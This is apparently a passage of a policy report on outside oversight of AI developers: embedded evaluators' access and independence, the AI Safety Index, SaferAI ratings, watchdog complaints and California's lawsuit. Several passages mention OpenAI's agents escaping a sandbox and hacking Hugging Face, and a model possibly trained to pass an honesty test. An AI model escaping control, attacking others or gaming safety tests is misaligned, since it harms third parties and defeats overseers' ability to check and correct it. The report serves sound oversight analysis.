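| OpenAI and Transluce | Unclear | Selected models, safety tests and results, and approved researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Both agree on a review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Unclear |
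| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI's rights are unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company hardware and office space there, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR's scope at OpenAI is much narrower. Since the same organisation does the work at both companies, the difference comes from what each developer was willing to agree to rather than from METR's competence.

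The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in his newsletter, thezvi. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but it can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. For example, if an employee said that managers ignored a warning during training, Apollo could look for a written record of the warning. If Apollo found no record and OpenAI did not confirm the claim, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

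Published terms do not show how access works in practice. OpenAI's planned two-day visit in July became six days over three visits, while SecureBio got one day less with GPT-6 Astra than agreed. An evaluator with the right to interview staff may also find few people willing to talk. The new arrangements will be easier to judge once the evaluators have reported what they asked for and what they received.

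### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November terms fall far short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

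Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Balesni and the two researchers dismissed with him also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

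OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said in the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

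The assessments may well satisfy the Accord, which asked for independent evaluation without specifying how much access evaluators should have. They do not meet Altman's pledge as most people would understand it. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read internal messages would find it hard to do the job. Starting with limited trials is reasonable, and four competent evaluators will probably learn things that OpenAI did not know. But OpenAI set no date for giving them the access Altman promised, so it will be hard to tell when the company has broken the pledge.

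### Money and business ties

METR relies on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of their free tokens. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss of control. The AI Office has legal power over developers, so its decision to pay for METR's expertise is a form of official recognition.

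The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rules address the concern that developers pay it, but not the concern that people who know each other well and share similar views may be too trusting. METR's harsh review in May is some evidence against this second concern.

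Faculty's position is different, because Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of $200 million a year from each. On the day they announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what independence requires, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The letter's conditions include the following:

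- A frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator.
- An evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the developer.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

The second condition is the hardest for Faculty to meet. Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could hurt Accenture's sales and its relationship with Anthropic. Accenture does know how companies use AI in practice, which a small nonprofit may not. It also plans to do similar work for other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes. Having more clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on the AI industry as a whole.

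OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach to outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays them with money or cheaper computing, and the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This meets the letter's third condition on paper. But an evaluator that wants another contract may soften its findings, even if the fee for the current one is fixed.

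Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI also raises questions about its independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work could make models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to tell the public whether the run was safe.

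### Proposed remedies

Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long term. With pooled funding, no evaluator would depend on a fee from the company it examined, but pooling might achieve little without the random assignment that accompanied it in Gujarat. Public funding makes evaluators depend on a government, which may not welcome bad news about national champions it wants to succeed.

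Accreditation would let someone other than the developer decide which evaluators are qualified. Hadfield and Clark's licences for private regulators would be one form of accreditation, and California's proposed register of auditors would be a weaker form. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes standards for auditing frontier developers but does not sell audits.

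Firms that obtained accreditation would profit from it, especially if the law required developers to buy accredited audits. A large accounting or consulting firm could easily afford the paperwork and insurance an accrediting body might demand, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might not. Large firms' support for accreditation is therefore weak evidence that it would improve evaluations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and strict accreditation rules could have that effect.

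Financial auditing commonly uses rotation to limit how close an examiner can get to a client. American law, for example, requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. But rotation did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. AI has few evaluators to rotate, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. If developers also barred evaluators from working for a competitor at the same time, each evaluator would depend more on one client, and developers would have fewer replacements to choose from.

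A right to publish would be easier to introduce, because it needs no new institution. The open letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. The next day Anthropic accepted much of this in METR's case.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and newer evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving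 SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar partner makes sense, but it leaves SecureBio assessing a company that will soon decide whether to give it more rights. An independent body could make that decision instead, using published criteria.

### Which jobs the evaluators do

Evaluators mainly check developers by running tests, reading internal records and questioning staff. METR's work in 2025 and 2026 shows that they can find errors a developer has missed. The November agreements with OpenAI cover models and safeguards more than the company's conduct. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's terms are broader because they let METR report on the company's practices.

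Outside evaluators also have a small part in writing standards. METR developed an early model for developers' safety frameworks and is now trying to set norms for access and publication. Developers can choose whether to adopt these ideas.

Outside evaluators have limited authority to judge developers. METR can conclude that a risk report does not support its claims, and others may believe METR because of its expertise. But Anthropic has not agreed to treat such a conclusion as binding, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. An evaluator could influence a launch by persuading the company's managers or board, just as an internal adviser could.

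Evaluators cannot impose penalties. They can embarrass a developer by publishing what they found, or stop working with it, though they would then lose their access. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's investigators had spent six days studying that hack, but only a public official could ask a court to penalise OpenAI for it.

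## Watchdogs that nobody appointed

METR could study the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI gave it access. Other groups judge developers without an invitation or a legal mandate. They don't need a developer's permission to publish, and they have no special access that a developer could withdraw. But they mostly see only what developers have made public, and developers can ignore their conclusions.

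A self-appointed watchdog can gain influence by using methods that anyone can check, by drawing on inside knowledge of a company, or by asking an official to enforce a law. Its verdict can also matter if the press, customers or investors take it up.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known public scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance.

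The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale on which a B is worth 3.0 and a C 2.0.

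| | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Anthropic fell 0.04 short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Anthropic's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.04, just enough to close the gap. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one reviewer to have caused.

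The grades also partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' statements are true, and that it cannot assess how well they protect their model weights. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit and also leaves gaps in the evidence for other indicators. The four companies that did not answer took the bottom four places. One of them, xAI, had answered before and fell from fourth place to seventh.

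Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it would struggle to meet some indicators, such as protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But Mistral had also not published a safety framework, which it could have done while still releasing open models.

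### A grader that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI, so companies can object that it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer that thinks the ban is a mistake can lose credit for saying so. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also uses the results in political arguments. The American Bazaar reported that when the previous edition came out, he complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards.

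The statement on superintelligence has little effect on the grades by itself. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so it would count for about a sixtieth of the total if reviewers weighted those ten indicators equally. The institute's choice of domains matters more. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, makes up a sixth of the overall score, although leading governance frameworks do not explicitly include it. Without that domain, Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, but the top three companies would stay in the same order. A reader who rejects the institute's politics therefore has more reason to doubt the harshness of the grades than the order of the top three.

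The institute publishes the evidence it gives reviewers, so a company can point out errors. But it also chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence, and no outside body hears appeals.

### Open methods

SaferAI, which specialises in risk management, rates the safety frameworks that developers publish. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

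Anyone who disagrees with one of SaferAI's weights can change it and recalculate the ratings. Nobody can do this with the AI Safety Index, because each reviewer weighs the indicators privately. But SaferAI's ratings show what a company has promised, and a company with an excellent framework may not follow it. The AI Safety Index also covers some conduct, such as how companies have responded to serious incidents.

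The two scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own reviewers set the grades. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both scorecards.

Open methods are most convincing when a promise contains a number. In August 2025, xAI published a policy that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, noticed the contradiction.

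Anyone could repeat this check by comparing two company documents, but xAI did not accept that it had broken its policy. It said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit. xAI may have become more careful, or it may have trained the model to pass the test. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the criticism had any effect.

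### The Midas Project's complaint

Before its allegations of September 2026, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. It said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

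OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

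The Midas Project had a good argument about procedure, because OpenAI explained its reading of the rule only in the safety report it published with the model. A company that can interpret its own rule at launch can easily find that it has complied. The group had a weaker case on the facts, since it could not test the model's independence inside OpenAI. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

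The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office was building its AI expertise and still watching OpenAI's safety practices, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Bonta talked about chatbots that harm minors, and his office had already been overseeing OpenAI's restructuring, so his remarks may not have been a response to the Midas Project.

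After the Hugging Face hack in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied the same kind of safeguards to models used inside the company. Bonta's November lawsuit relied on the hack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

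There is no good evidence that the Midas Project's complaint led to the suit. The complaint raised doubts about OpenAI's safeguards five months before the hack, but the state sued only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI in September, which the Midas Project had no power to do. Even so, his office said in November that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

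### Petitions and credit

An earlier campaign shows how easily a watchdog can get too much credit. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, which they said would misuse its charitable assets. OpenAI took the petition seriously enough to send a formal reply five weeks later, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which it accused the group of "serious misconceptions". In October, Bonta announced that he had won concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety.

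But Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so the investigation must have started about a year before the petition. The petitioners may have strengthened his position in the negotiations, but the restructuring went ahead despite their call to halt it.

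The same caution applies to the civil society organisations whose 2026 letter urged the European Commission to use its new powers over AI developers. The Commission began formally questioning developers in August, but it had its own reasons to do so, because its powers had just taken effect and two developers had reported hacking incidents. The letter might still have shown officials that the public would support them in a dispute with a large company. The evidence of its influence would be stronger if an official cited it as a reason for a decision, or if the Commission met a specific demand that it had not already planned to meet.

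### Testing without permission

Watchdogs could rely less on developers' documents if they could test models themselves. But many companies' terms of use forbid the tests that reveal dangers, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A researcher who runs these tests could lose access or face a lawsuit.

In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. The organisers also wanted someone outside the company to help decide who counted as a good-faith researcher. Otherwise a company could withdraw protection from a tester whose findings embarrassed it.

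The campaign had some success. Its organisers reported that OpenAI had extended its existing protections to academic research on model safety in response to an early draft of their proposal. Their account is better evidence of the campaign's influence than timing alone, though they had an interest in claiming success. The protection was still a company policy that OpenAI could interpret or change. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a related request to exempt AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks. It thought the researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' own controls rather than from that law.

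A safe harbour for testing would not protect watchdogs from every legal cost. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and the Midas Project for information about their funders and their communications on SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and looking for ties between the groups and competitors. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a large company's lawyers takes time and money that a small nonprofit could have spent checking developers.

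### Inside knowledge

Employees know things that scorecards cannot capture. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised publicly within days, and OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. The report clearly prompted the change, because Altman was responding directly to it. The documents were easy to understand, and OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a product.

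Employees have less influence when they ask for something expensive. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such employees are unusually credible when they call for restraint, because their jobs and shares may lose value if development slows. But they often cannot publish the internal evidence behind their views, so outsiders have to take much of what they say on trust.

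Amodei's essay two months later had almost the same title, and Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier". The employees may have persuaded the two chief executives or made the idea easier for them to support in public. The Hugging Face hack or their own companies' research could also explain their support. Even so, the White House Accord did not include a slower pace.

Inside knowledge can also help outsiders understand a decision that is already public. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Outsiders could have guessed at this pressure but not confirmed it from the policy. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety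 researchers may discourage others from being this open.

### Press, customers and investors

The press has given the AI Safety Index much more reach than the Future of Life Institute could have given it alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the Index's finding that four leading developers had weakened promises to pause. Later that month, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* used the same finding in covering the Hugging Face hack. Journalists could use the Index quickly because it had already compared the companies and reduced a long record to a few grades.

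Publicity did not make every company cooperate. Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without success, and xAI stopped answering after several editions of unflattering coverage. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it also had new laws to prepare for, so its rise is weak evidence that the grades influenced it.

Customers and investors could penalise developers financially, which journalists cannot do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the results raised questions about the companies they buy from, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. A large AI customer could promise to favour highly graded developers, as Home Depot did with certified timber, but if it required a grade of B or better, none of the nine companies in the index would qualify.
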